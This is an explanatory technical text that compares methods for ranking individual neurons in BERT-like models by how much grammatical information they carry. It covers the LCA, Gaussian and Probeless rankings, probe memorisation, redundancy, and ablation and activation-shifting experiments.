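The accuracy gap between the top and bottom neurons is weak evidence for the ranking, because the search for the penalty selects partly for a wide gap. A penalty's score is half the accuracy gap between the top and bottom 20% of neurons under masking, minus half the accuracy the full probe loses. Suppose a weak penalty gives 90% accuracy with the top neurons and 70% with the bottom ones, and doesn't lower the full probe's accuracy. Its score is 10. A stronger penalty gives 80% and 20%, and lowers the full probe's accuracy by 6 points. Its score is 30 − 3 = 27, so the search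 selects it, even though both the full probe and the top neurons are less accurate.

A strong L1 penalty can easily widen the gap because it sets the weights of many neurons to zero, and those neurons cannot help the probe under masking, whatever they encode. The accuracy term in the score limits this, but a one-point loss in accuracy changes the score no more than a one-point change in the gap does. Testing on new words would reveal a probe that had overfit to particular words, but it doesn't solve this problem, because the search fits the ranking to the masking procedure.

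The comparison with random neurons is more informative, because the search does not use them. It supports the ranking strongly for part of speech but only weakly for more complex labels. CCG supertagging, one of the other tasks, gives each word one of 1,272 labels describing how it combines with its neighbours. In BERT, accuracy was 75.1% with the top 20% of neurons and 71.1% with a random 20%. In a transformer version of ELMo, accuracy was between 67% and 72% with the top, random and bottom neurons. Durrani and colleagues attribute the high accuracy of random neurons to redundancy.

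### How few neurons are enough?

Durrani and colleagues also looked for the smallest set of top neurons that could replace the whole model. They trained a probe on all 9,984 neurons in BERT's layers, then trained new probes on the top neurons, adding 1% of the neurons at a time until accuracy came within 0.5 points of the full probe. For part of speech, about 400 neurons were enough, reaching 95.9% accuracy compared with the full probe's 96.0%. Chunking (dividing a sentence into short phrases) needed 1,000 neurons, and CCG supertagging 1,500.

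This result comes from retraining the probe, so it avoids the problems of masking. It shows that a linear probe needs only a small part of BERT to predict parts of speech. It doesn't show that the probe needs these particular 400 neurons, because the published comparison doesn't include a probe retrained on 400 random neurons.

Selectivity rose from 14 to 32 points with the top neurons, but this result lacks the same comparison with random neurons. Any probe with fewer inputs can memorise less, so selectivity might also rise with 400 random neurons. The increase makes memorisation a less likely explanation for the probe's accuracy, but it is not evidence that the ranking found the best neurons.

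### Measuring information with a lower bound

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues evaluated Gaussian ranking by mutual information, which measures how much a word's vector reduces the uncertainty about its attribute. For a value z and a vector h, it is

I(z; h) = H(z) − H(z | h)

H(z) is the uncertainty about the value before seeing the vector, in bits. For two equally common tenses, it is 1 bit. H(z | h) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the vector. Nobody can compute it exactly, because it depends on the true probability of each value given each possible vector. A probe gives an estimate of these probabilities, and the average of −log₂ p(z | h) over all words measures how badly the probe predicts the correct values. For any probe,

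average of −log₂ p(z | h) = H(z | h) + average error of the probabilities

where the error is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's. KL divergence is never negative, so using the average in place of H(z | h) can only make the estimated information too low. The result is a lower bound on the true information, apart from sampling error in the test data.

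The bound can be very loose if the probe is overconfident. Suppose the two tenses are equally common and a probe is right for 90% of words. The estimate is 0.53 bits if the probe always assigns a probability of 90% to the tense it predicts, but 0.002 bits if it always assigns 99.9%, although the predictions are the same.

Accuracy can also be misleading. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found that the probe was slightly more than 65% accurate for Latin, averaged over attributes, but always guessing the most common value does equally well. The information estimate was close to zero, which better reflects how little the probe gained over guessing.

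To compare attributes, they divide the estimate by H(z), so that 1 means the vector removes all uncertainty. They tested multilingual BERT and fastText on 36 languages. With the best two neurons, fastText averaged 0.31, about twice as much as BERT. With 50 neurons, the difference was only 0.05. On average, about 10 neurons were enough for fastText, compared with 35 for BERT. They conclude that fastText concentrates grammatical information in fewer dimensions. But the difference is smaller as a share of the vector, because those neurons make up 3.3% of fastText's 300 dimensions and 4.6% of BERT's 768.

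### When the estimate falls

Adding a neuron can never reduce the true information, since a perfect probe could ignore it, but the Gaussian probe's estimates sometimes fall. For grammatical case, they began to drop in each of five randomly chosen languages once enough neurons were added. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues attribute this to neurons whose activations don't follow a Gaussian distribution. Adding such a neuron can make the probe's probabilities worse even if the neuron is informative.

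They therefore report the highest estimate from any subset of the selected neurons. If 30 neurons give 0.40 and 40 neurons give 0.35, the reported value for 40 neurons is still 0.40. This is reasonable for a lower bound, because the 40 neurons include the 30 and so contain at least as much information. However, the reported curve can never go down. Where it flattens, the additional neurons may add no information, or the probe may be unable to use the information they add. Thirty-five neurons is thus the point where this probe mostly stops improving, and the information in BERT may be spread more widely.

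### Why 35 and 400 are not comparable

The two numbers from these studies measure different things, so they don't show that Gaussian ranking finds a much more compact set of neurons than LCA.

| | About 35 neurons | About 400 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Torroba Hennigen and colleagues | Durrani and colleagues |
| Neurons available | 768, from the final layer | 9,984, from all layers |
| Labels | The values of one attribute at a time | 44 part-of-speech tags at once |
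| Languages | 36, averaged | English |
| Probe | Gaussian, fitted once | Linear, retrained for each set |
| Stopping point | Where adding neurons brings little more information, with at most 50 selected | Accuracy within 0.5 points of the full probe |
| Neurons added at a time | 1 | About 100 |

Which result looks more compact depends on how compactness is measured. 35 neurons is the smaller count, but it is 4.6% of the neurons available, while 400 is 4.0%. The 400 neurons also cover 44 tags, or about nine neurons per tag, whereas the 35 distinguish only the values of a single attribute, often just two.

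A model's layers repeat much of the same information. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that probes could predict a word's inflection well, and with high selectivity, at every depth of modern language models. A probe with access to all the layers therefore has many similar signals available, and the L2 term may spread weight over several of them. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, also note that neuron variances differ strikingly between layers, and recommend standardising the neurons before probing. Without this step, a neuron's place in a ranking of the whole model depends partly on the layer it comes from.

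The permitted loss of accuracy alone can considerably change how many neurons are needed. When Durrani and colleagues allowed a loss of about 2 points instead of 0.5, the number fell from 400 to 250 for part of speech and from 1,500 to 698 for CCG supertagging. *Interpreting Arabic Transformer Models* (2022) allowed a loss of 1% and needed between 5% and 10% of the neurons, depending on the task. *Neuron Empirical Gradient* (2024) instead chose the number of neurons that gave the best accuracy on validation data, and most tasks needed no more than 256. These counts are hard to interpret without knowing the labels, layers, probe and threshold used.

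### Enough neurons, but not the only ones

If a probe retrained on the top 400 neurons matches the full probe, those neurons are sufficient for that kind of probe, but others may be too. Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021), in *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?*, compared the top and bottom 5% of BERT's neurons, about 500 each, as ranked by LCA. The top neurons predicted part of speech with 96.0% accuracy and the bottom ones with 94.9%. In XLNet, another transformer, the figures were 96.5% and 91.2%. After they trained XLNet further to classify the sentiment of sentences, the figures were 95.0% and 35.2%. This comparison can therefore detect when information is concentrated in the top neurons, and it found very little concentration in the original BERT.

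Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022) added random neurons to this kind of comparison in *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*. They trained probes on RoBERTa to predict whether a word begins a phrase, ends it, lies inside it or forms a phrase by itself. Probes given the top, bottom or random neurons performed about equally well, and any 20–30% of the neurons were enough to match a probe that used all of them. On a task that combined the vectors of two words, random neurons sometimes did better than the top-ranked ones.

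A ranking may still help when the set is very small. *NeuroActiSep*, more recent work on detecting made-up answers, tested this with a stricter control. It compared sets of 4 to 256 selected neurons with 250 random sets, matching the number of neurons in each layer. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the selected neurons beat the random average at every size in all three models. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, they beat it only up to 64 neurons in one model and 128 in another, and at no size in the third. A similar control for tense or number would show at what list sizes, if any, LCA and Gaussian ranking find better neurons than chance.

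Neurons can be redundant in their effect on a model's predictions as well as in what a probe can read from them. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) studied six feed-forward neurons involved in using "an" before a vowel. It switched off nearly all the other feed-forward neurons in the same layers and tested all 64 combinations of the six, using KL divergence to measure how far the model's predictions moved from normal. The divergence was 4.56 with none of the six active and 0.06 with all of them. One neuron alone reduced it to 0.68, but some combinations of the others could make up for that neuron's absence. A list containing only the strongest neuron would therefore be nearly sufficient but would omit others that can serve the same function.

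The test also cannot show that the top neurons are the best ones, because information the probe cannot use is missed by both the ranking and the test. In the earlier example, a neuron has the same average but different variances for the two tenses. LCA ranks it last, and a new linear probe trained on that neuron alone does no better than guessing. The test appears to confirm the ranking, although a Gaussian probe can predict tense from the neuron. Gaussian ranking may likewise miss an informative neuron with an unusual distribution, and the test then uses the same Gaussian probe. Detecting these errors requires a probe that was not used to produce the ranking, which is why Antverg and Belinkov tested each ranking with more than one probe.

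## Separating the quality of the probe from the quality of the ranking

When a probe predicts tense accurately from the top 50 neurons of a ranking, the ranking may be good, the probe may be powerful enough to do well even with poorly chosen neurons, or both. A weak probe can also do badly with the best neurons available. Suppose Gaussian ranking reaches 90% with a Gaussian probe, and LCA reaches 85% with a linear probe. The 5-point gap doesn't show that Gaussian ranking found better neurons, because the probes differ too. Antverg and Belinkov addressed this problem by also testing each probe with the other methods' rankings.

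### The crossed experiment

They used two probes, the linear one from LCA and the Gaussian one, and seven rankings: LCA, Gaussian, Probeless, the reverse of each, and a random order. For each of the 14 combinations, they gave the probe only the first k neurons of the ranking, for k up to 150, and measured its accuracy. They retrained the linear probe for each k, which avoids the problems of masking. They did this in all 156 configurations for M-BERT and repeated the experiment with XLM-R.

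Any gap in accuracy comes from the probes when two probes use the same ranking, and from the rankings when the same probe is used with two rankings. The random and reversed orders show how much a probe can achieve with neurons that no method would rank highly. The Probeless ranking is useful for comparing the probes because neither probe produced it.

### Three patterns of accuracy

Antverg and Belinkov sorted the configurations by their accuracy curves with k-means, an algorithm that divides items into a chosen number of groups of similar items. They asked for three groups and got these:

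- Standard: every forward ranking gives higher accuracy than the random order, which in turn gives higher accuracy than every reversed ranking. Almost half of the configurations follow this pattern.
- G>L: beyond a certain number of neurons, the Gaussian probe with a random or even a reversed ranking is more accurate than the linear probe with LCA's ranking.
- L>G: the Gaussian probe soon fails, and the linear probe with a random or reversed ranking is more accurate than the Gaussian probe with its own ranking.

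K-means always returns as many groups as the researcher asks for, so the result doesn't show that there are exactly three types of configuration. But the surprising cases don't depend on the grouping. In a G>L configuration, someone who compared only the accuracies would conclude that a random order ranks neurons better than LCA does. XLM-R gave very similar results, and most configurations followed the same pattern in both models.

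All three methods still tend to rank informative neurons above uninformative ones. Across all configurations, each probe was significantly more accurate with a forward ranking than with the random order, and significantly more accurate with the random order than with a reversed ranking. It is harder to compare the methods with each other.

### Why the Gaussian probe does well with poor rankings

With 10 neurons, the Gaussian probe was significantly more accurate than the linear probe for six of the seven rankings. With 50 and with 150 neurons, it was significantly more accurate for five. At 150, the two exceptions were LCA and Probeless, where the linear probe was significantly better. The Gaussian probe was ahead with its own ranking, the random order and all three reversed rankings, so most of its wins at this size came with poorly chosen neurons. (The tests treat the 156 configurations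 as independent, but these come from 52 datasets, each used at three layers. The true p-values are probably somewhat higher.)

Antverg and Belinkov attribute the Gaussian probe's success to memorisation. In every configuration and with every ranking, the Gaussian probe was less selective than the linear probe once k passed a certain point. Their parameter counts make this explanation plausible. For an attribute with two values and 150 neurons, the linear probe has 150 weights and a constant for each value, or 302 parameters in total. The Gaussian probe has 150 averages, 150 variances and 11,175 covariances for each value, or 22,950 in total, so it can store much more about individual words.

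Part of speech shows the effect most clearly, since most of its configurations follow the G>L pattern. Pronouns, determiners and other function words belong to small closed sets, so a probe can predict the label by recognising the word. For the other attributes, the minimum of 100 word types per value removed most function words, and Antverg and Belinkov found that this made memorisation harder.

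The Gaussian probe's curved boundaries may also help it by capturing real grammatical information that a linear probe misses. Stańczak and colleagues' work on the latent-variable probe gives this some support. When they replaced its linear classifier with a small neural network, 50 random neurons accounted for an estimated 26% of the uncertainty about the attribute, up from 21%. A second hidden layer added almost nothing. The gain is modest, but it suggests that memorisation may not explain the whole gap.

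Recent work on larger models gives little reason to expect flexible probes to improve on linear ones. *Model Internal Sleuthing* compared the selectivity of linear probes and small neural networks for inflection. For English, the neural networks were no more selective than the linear probes in most models and layers, and for Chinese, German, French and Russian they were mostly less selective. Turkish was an exception in several model families.

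Another way to check a probe is to test it on properties it should not detect. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences with known tense, voice, sentiment and subject area. They found that each linear probe was accurate for its own property and no better than chance for the others. This check would catch a tense probe that responds to sentiment, but not one that has memorised which verb forms are past.

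The L>G pattern arises for attributes with few or no informative neurons that follow a Gaussian distribution. The Gaussian probe's accuracy then stays mediocre and eventually falls as the probe receives more neurons, sometimes below the accuracy of always guessing the most common value. Animacy in Russian, at layer 2 of XLM-R, is one example. The overly narrow Gaussians for rare values could also contribute. In either case, a low score for Gaussian ranking with its own probe may be due more to the probe than to the neurons selected.

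### Comparing probes on random neurons

If the neurons are random, no ranking can influence the result, and any difference in performance must come from the probes. Stańczak and colleagues used this approach to evaluate their latent-variable probe, which learns one set of weights that works with any subset of neurons. Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw five random subsets of the neurons.
2. For each subset, set all the other neurons to zero and measure how well the probe predicts the labels.
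3. Adjust the probe's weights to improve its average prediction.
4. Adjust the chance of drawing each neuron, so that useful neurons appear more often.

The name comes from treating the subset, C, as a latent (unobserved) variable. The probe's prediction for a word is an average over all possible subsets:

P(z | h) = Σ P(z | C, h) P(C), summed over all subsets C

This sum has 2^768 terms, far too many to compute. Training instead maximises a lower bound on the log-likelihood, which for each word is

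log P(z | h) ≥ E[log P(z, C | h)] + H(q)

Here q is the distribution from which the algorithm draws subsets, E is the average over those subsets, and H(q) is the entropy of q. The entropy is high when q gives many subsets a reasonable chance of being drawn, so this term discourages the algorithm from settling on a single subset. An ordinary linear probe is the special case in which every draw contains all the neurons.

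The probe has two versions. In the Poisson version, each neuron has a positive number w and enters the subset independently with probability w/(1 + w). If every w is 1, subsets contain 384 neurons on average and almost never fewer than 340, so the probe is not trained on very small sets. In the conditional Poisson version, the algorithm first picks a size, with all sizes equally likely, and then a subset of that size, so about one subset in 77 has 10 neurons or fewer.

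For each combination of language and attribute, Stańczak and colleagues drew 100 random subsets of each size and gave every probe the same subsets. The table shows how often each version produced a higher information estimate than the Gaussian or linear probe.

| Comparison | 10 neurons | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional Poisson above Gaussian | 50% | 58% | 70% | 99% | 100% |
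| Poisson above Gaussian | 21% | 49% | 66% | 98% | 100% |
| Conditional Poisson above linear | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Poisson above linear | 95% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 97% |

The linear probe did poorly largely because of masking, which Antverg and Belinkov avoided by retraining. With all 768 neurons available, it had the highest average estimate of the four, at 0.78 compared with 0.71 for both versions of the latent-variable probe.

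Whether the Gaussian probe or the conditional Poisson probe does better on the same neurons depends on the measure. With 50 random neurons, the Gaussian probe was 80% accurate on average and the conditional Poisson probe 73%, but their average information estimates were −1.20 and 0.18, respectively. A negative estimate means that the probe's probabilities are worse than simply using how common each value is. The Gaussian probe is right more often, but it can be extremely confident when it is wrong.

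These results also support the explanation of the G>L pattern, since a probe that reaches 80% with 50 random neurons can score well without a good ranking. They do not show how the probes compare on carefully chosen neurons. Stańczak and colleagues tested that too, but each probe selected its own neurons, so scores again depended on both the probe and the selection. In that test, the conditional Poisson probe performed about as well as the Gaussian probe with few neurons and far better with many.

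*Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training* (2024) later used the latent-variable approach to identify the most informative neurons for each language.

### Comparing rankings with the same probe

In the crossed experiment, holding the probe fixed makes the comparison of rankings fairer. The table orders the three methods by accuracy for each probe, using Antverg and Belinkov's significance tests. Every difference within a cell is significant at the 5% level.

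| Neurons | Order with the linear probe | Order with the Gaussian probe |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Gaussian ranking, Probeless, LCA | Gaussian ranking, Probeless, LCA |
| 50 | LCA, Gaussian ranking, Probeless | Gaussian ranking, LCA, Probeless |
| 150 | LCA, Probeless, Gaussian ranking | Gaussian ranking, LCA, Probeless |

With 10 neurons, the linear probe does worse with LCA's ranking than with either of the others, even though LCA's ranking came from a linear probe. Suppressors may explain this, because they contribute little unless the neurons whose noise they cancel are also among the 10. A longer list is more likely to include both, and by 50 neurons LCA's ranking is the best for the linear probe.

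Antverg and Belinkov suggest that Gaussian ranking loses its lead with the linear probe because its greedy search tries a smaller share of the possible sets as the list grows, and because the ranking overlooks non-Gaussian neurons that a linear probe could use. They conclude that Gaussian ranking picks a few informative neurons well but misses many others.

Both probe-based methods do better with their own probe when the lists of neurons are longer. At 150 neurons, Gaussian ranking comes first with the Gaussian probe and last with the linear probe, while LCA comes first with the linear probe and second with the Gaussian probe. Testing each ranking only with its own probe would not reveal this advantage.

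### Does testing with a probe favour probe-based rankings?

Fan and colleagues go further and argue that testing with a classifier favours rankings that come from classifiers in general. The argument has three premises:

1. A probe-based method gives a neuron a high rank because its probe can make use of that neuron.
2. The test measures how well a probe can make use of the top neurons, and similar probes can use similar neurons.
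3. A method such as Probeless does not choose neurons for their usefulness to a probe.

If all three hold, a probe-based ranking will score higher than an equally good ranking from another method.

The first premise fits Gaussian ranking well, because the method selects neurons directly by the probe's performance. It fits LCA less well, because a neuron can have a large weight in a probe with 768 neurons without being useful in a small set, as LCA's last place with 10 neurons shows. Each ranking's advantage with its own probe supports the second premise. The third accurately describes how Probeless works, although large differences in averages do generally help a linear probe.

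Whether the result is a bias also depends on what the ranking is for. If the goal is a compact linear detector, accuracy with a linear probe is the right measure, and any advantage LCA gets is fair. The test is unfair only if the ranking is meant to identify neurons that carry the information in any form, or neurons that the model itself uses.

Fan and colleagues tested the claim by training a linear classifier, without a regularization penalty, on the top neurons from each of four methods. For each part-of-speech tag, the classifier had to separate words with the tag from an equal number of other words, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. The table shows the accuracy averaged over all tags and BERT layers.

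| Ranking | 30 neurons | 50 | 70 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 95% | 97% | 98% | 98% |
| Lasso | 93% | 95% | 95% | 96% |
| Probeless | 92% | 94% | 95% | 96% |
| IoU | 91% | 93% | 94% | 95% |
| Random | 81% | 86% | 89% | 92% |

Fan and colleagues see the higher scores of lasso and ridge as evidence that the test favours probe-based methods, but most of the gaps are tiny. Lasso leads Probeless by only 1 point at 30 and 50 neurons, and the two tie at 70 and 100. Scores are rounded to the nearest point, so a 1-point gap could be close to zero. Only ridge has a larger lead over Probeless, at 2 or 3 points. That is small in absolute terms, but at 30 neurons it means an error rate of 5% instead of 8%.

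The table also omits LCA and Gaussian ranking, so it cannot show whether the test favours either of them. Using a probe cannot by itself explain why ridge does so much better than lasso, since both use a linear probe and differ only in the penalty. Ridge's similarity to the test could still contribute, because the test classifier has no penalty and a weak ridge penalty may change the weights less than lasso's L1 penalty does. A strong L1 penalty also tends to favour neurons with large mean differences, which would explain why lasso's accuracy is so close to that of Probeless.

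In Fan and colleagues' own test, ridge's neurons were the most predictive at every size. This conflicts with another of their suggestions, that ridge may select correlated neurons that carry redundant information and are not the most predictive. Either ridge's lists are less redundant than they suspect, or the classifier's bias toward ridge is strong enough to hide the redundancy.

Fan and colleagues also point to the accuracy of random neurons, which reaches 92% with 100 neurons, as a sign that the classifier memorises. It may do so, particularly for rare tags. The rarest tag has 204 examples, which leaves about 286 training words for a classifier with up to 100 inputs. But BERT is highly redundant, so 100 random neurons may contain plenty of real information about parts of speech. A control task would help separate the two explanations, but the comparison does not include one.

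### Redundancy as a rival explanation

Probeless may score lower because its list can include several near-copies of a good neuron, which together contain little more information than one of them. Suppose 30 independent neurons each have a mean difference of 0.5 and a variance of 1. Under the Gaussian assumptions used earlier, a probe that uses all 30 is 91% accurate. If the 30 are instead 10 independent neurons that each appear three times, the copies add no information, and no probe can be more than 79% accurate.

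The crossed experiment gives some evidence for this explanation. With 50 and 150 neurons, the Gaussian probe is more accurate on LCA's ranking, which was produced without it, than on Probeless's. With 50 neurons, the linear probe is also more accurate on the Gaussian ranking than on Probeless's. Redundancy can explain both results, whereas a probe's advantage on its own ranking cannot. However, the Gaussian probe is linear when all values share a covariance matrix, so both probes could work better with the same neurons.

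In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues made the test fairer by training a new logistic regression on the neurons chosen by each method, including ranking by mean difference. This removes differences between probes, but logistic regression is still closer to LCA than to Probeless. Their provably best small sets of neurons avoid poor selection, except that the initial filter by mean difference can discard suppressors.

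Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, compared two ways of selecting which of 9,216 neurons across BERT's 12 layers distinguish AI-written from human text. One kept the neurons with non-zero weights in a linear probe with an L1 penalty. The other scored each neuron by how well its activation alone separates the two kinds of text. Across texts from six language models, the two selections overlapped by only 0.05 to 0.19 (intersection over union). For texts from the model MPT, the single-neuron method selected 784 neurons and the L1 probe selected 61. Blicharz and Grunwald suggest that the L1 selection is less likely to include near-duplicates.

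They evaluated the selections with a separate L2-penalized probe and report that the L1 neurons did as well or better for four of the six models, with far fewer neurons. This would support the redundancy explanation, but the published numbers are hard to interpret. They describe the test as keeping the selected neurons and replacing all others with their averages. For MPT, they report that the L1 selection lowers accuracy by 0.05 points in this test, but another table in the same paper implies a loss of about 7.5 points from keeping a very similar set of 52 neurons. The smaller figure would make more sense if they had removed the selected neurons and kept the rest, which is how they describe the test at one point. In that case, the small loss would show that the probe works nearly as well without those neurons, not that they are sufficient. The low overlap between the two selections does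 not depend on this test.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines the best selection without relying on a probe, at least for small problems. It studies sparse autoencoders, which convert a model's activations into a longer list of features, most of them zero for any given input. On artificial data, an exhaustive search can find the best set of features. Ranking the features one at a time came close to the best achievable score but needed more features to get there, as expected if features are redundant. On realistic data, the one-at-a-time ranking needed the fewest features in one type of autoencoder, while sparse logistic regression needed the fewest in another. Autoencoder features may be less redundant than BERT's neurons, so these results may not apply to BERT.

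### A test that could separate bias from redundancy

A third probe, unrelated to either LCA or Gaussian ranking, can help distinguish the two explanations. One option is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each word the most common value among the training words with the most similar activations. Suppose LCA leads Probeless by 4 points with a linear probe. If the lead is still 4 points with the nearest-neighbour classifier, bias in the linear probe is unlikely to be the cause. If the lead disappears, bias is the better explanation. If it shrinks to 1 point, that suggests most of the original gap came from the probe.

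Researchers could also remove the redundancy directly by going down the Probeless list and skipping any neuron that has a correlation above, say, 0.9 with one already chosen. If the shortened list matches LCA with every probe, redundancy caused the gap. If it still falls short of LCA with every probe, Probeless is probably choosing less informative neurons for some other reason, such as their scale.

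If the third probe is a nearest-neighbour method, researchers would need to standardise the activations first. Such methods measure distances between words, and neurons with large activations dominate those distances. Probeless favours the same neurons, so without standardisation the new probe would replace one bias with another. A neural network would be a poor choice on its own because it can imitate a linear probe. Using several unrelated probes would reduce the influence of any single one, and testing them only on lemmas absent from the training data would reduce the benefit of memorisation.

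## Changing the top neurons and watching the model's output

None of the tests with probes shows whether the model itself uses the top neurons. Antverg and Belinkov tested this by changing the neurons while the model was running, in four steps:

1. Run a sentence through the model up to a chosen layer, such as layer 7.
2. In the vector of every word that has the attribute, change the top k neurons and leave the others alone.
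3. Let the remaining layers process the changed vectors.
4. Check which word the model now predicts at each of those positions.

Suppose the sentence contains "makes" and the researcher changes the top 50 tense neurons. If the prediction becomes "made", the later layers use those neurons for tense. If it stays "makes", the later layers may not use those neurons, or they may get the same information from other neurons. If it becomes "and", the change has damaged something besides tense.

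This test doesn't use a probe, so memorisation by a probe can't affect the result. But the result can depend on what the researcher replaces the original activations with.

### Early evidence from translation models

Dalvi and colleagues had already removed neurons from a working model in 2018, when they introduced LCA. They compared LCA with a second method of their own, cross-model correlation analysis, which needs no labels. They trained three models for the same task on different data and with different random starting weights. Each neuron's score is its highest correlation with any neuron in another model:

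score(n) = max ρ(n, m), over all neurons m in the other models

The idea is that independently trained models will all develop the neurons that the task requires. Setting the top 50 neurons (2.5% of the total) to zero lowered translation quality by 15 to 20 points of BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for similarity to human translations. Setting the bottom 50 to zero lowered BLEU by only 0.5 points.

Dalvi and colleagues then removed neurons from an English–French model in the order of LCA's rankings for part of speech and for semantic tags. Both orders hurt translation less than removing the top cross-model neurons, but more than removing the bottom ones. They had expected this, because LCA identifies neurons related to one property and translation depends on many.

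The result shows that the translation model uses at least some of LCA's neurons, but not what it uses them for, since BLEU falls whether the model loses a word's part of speech or its meaning. A test of a tense ranking therefore needs to measure tense in the output. The bottom cross-model neurons are also an easy comparison, because the method selects them for being unimportant.

### Removing a property from the whole vector

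Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT uses a property by removing it from the whole vector instead of from selected neurons. They used Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP), which trains a linear probe for the property, deletes the directions the probe uses, and repeats until a new probe does no better than guessing. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

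The table shows results for BERT's last layer when the model could see the words. Before any change, BERT predicted about 94% of them correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the most common label | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
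| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe can detect phrase boundaries well above chance, but BERT predicts words just as well after this information is removed. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use the information in earlier layers but no longer need it in the last one. Across the six properties, they found almost no correlation between probe accuracy and how much removing a property affected word prediction. Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the phrase boundary result shows that a model can encode a property in a layer without using it there.

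The size of these effects depends heavily on the removal method. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for the first three properties. Its INLP runs deleted up to 779 directions, some of which must overlap because the vector has only 768 coordinates. For syntactic relations and the 45 tags, deleting random directions did more damage than deleting the property, so the experiment no longer showed that BERT used either property.

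They then tried two more precise methods. Mean projection deletes one direction per label, running from the average of all other words to the average of the words with that label. The one-against-rest version of Probeless uses the same difference. LEACE also uses the labels to choose which directions to remove, and is mathematically guaranteed to leave no linear information about the property. Removing syntactic relations lowered word accuracy by 85 points with INLP, 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE. Random deletions of the same size as those made by mean projection and LEACE lowered it by less than 1 point. BERT therefore does seem to use syntactic relations, but most of the drop with INLP came from removing other information along with them.

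### Setting neurons to zero

Antverg and Belinkov first tried ablation, setting the top k neurons of each ranking to zero. This had surprisingly little effect. In most configurations, they could zero about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without increasing the share of wrong predictions.

When errors appeared, they rarely concerned the attribute. Many of the wrong predictions were common words such as "and" and "if". With 600 to 700 neurons set to zero, the model mostly predicted meaningless punctuation. The rankings barely differed, and in some configurations a reversed ranking did better than the original.

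Taken alone, this could mean that none of the rankings finds the neurons that the model uses. Redundancy is a more likely explanation, because the later layers can get the same information from the remaining neurons. The task is also easy, because Antverg and Belinkov do not mask any words. The model is given "makes" and only has to reproduce it, so it can succeed as long as enough information about the word's identity remains.

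Zeroing also gives the later layers no signal for another tense, and it can move a neuron's activation further from the past-tense average.

### Moving neurons towards another value

The second intervention, translation, shifts each neuron in the direction of a different value of the attribute. (The name refers to movement in geometry, not to translating between languages.) If n is the neuron at rank r, and the word should change from value z to value z′, the new activation is

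h(n) + α(r) × [q(z′)(n) − q(z)(n)]

q(z)(n) is the neuron's average activation for words with value z, as in Probeless. The coefficient α(r) is β for the neuron at rank 1 and falls on a logarithmic scale to 0 for the last neuron, so a ranking affects both which neurons change and by how much.

Antverg and Belinkov tried values of β from 1 to 12 on separate data. Low values changed the attribute too rarely, while high values also caused more unrelated errors. They chose 8, a very large step. For example, if the top-ranked neuron averages 0.2 for present tense and 1.1 for past, and its activation for "makes" is 0.3, translation changes it to 0.3 + 8 × 0.9 = 7.5, far above the typical past-tense value. Such a large step may be necessary because the hundreds of unchanged neurons still indicate the present tense.

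They measured the error rate, which is the share of predictions that differ from the true word, and CLWV ("correct lemma, wrong value"), which is the share in which the model keeps the dictionary word but changes the attribute. The software library spaCy determines the lemma and value of each predicted word. A good intervention has a high CLWV and an error rate only slightly higher. Antverg and Belinkov's earlier workshop paper, *Are All Neurons Created Equal?*, gives two successful examples for English tense, in which "using" became "used" and "think" became "thought".

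Translation worked far better than ablation. For Spanish gender at layer 2 of M-BERT, translating the top 50 Probeless neurons gave a CLWV of 37% and an error rate of 49%. Zeroing the same neurons gave a CLWV of 0% and an error rate of 1%. The model clearly responds to these neurons, but the ablation test alone would not have shown this.

The order of the neurons mattered again. Every forward ranking did better than the random order, which sometimes raised the error rate slightly. The reversed rankings had no effect on the output.

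### Which ranking works best?

As k increases, CLWV rises and then levels off. Antverg and Belinkov report its value at this saturation point and the number of neurons needed to reach it. They define saturation as the first point after which CLWV grows by a factor of less than 1.05 twice in a row.

They tested tense and number in English, Spanish and French, and gender in Spanish and French, at three layers each, which gives 24 configurations per type of model. M-BERT and XLM-R gave different results, so they added models trained on a single language to decide between them. The table shows how often each ranking had the highest CLWV and the averages of their published results.

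| | M-BERT | XLM-R | Single-language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probeless highest | 19 | 11 | 13 |
| LCA highest | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| Gaussian ranking highest | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Tied for highest | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Average CLWV, Probeless | 25% | 20% | 36% |
| Average CLWV, LCA | 21% | 20% | 36% |
| Average CLWV, Gaussian ranking | 16% | 9% | 32% |
| Average neurons at saturation, Probeless | 59 | 51 | 33 |
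| Average neurons at saturation, LCA | 93 | 79 | 51 |
| Average neurons at saturation, Gaussian ranking | 91 | 90 | 52 |

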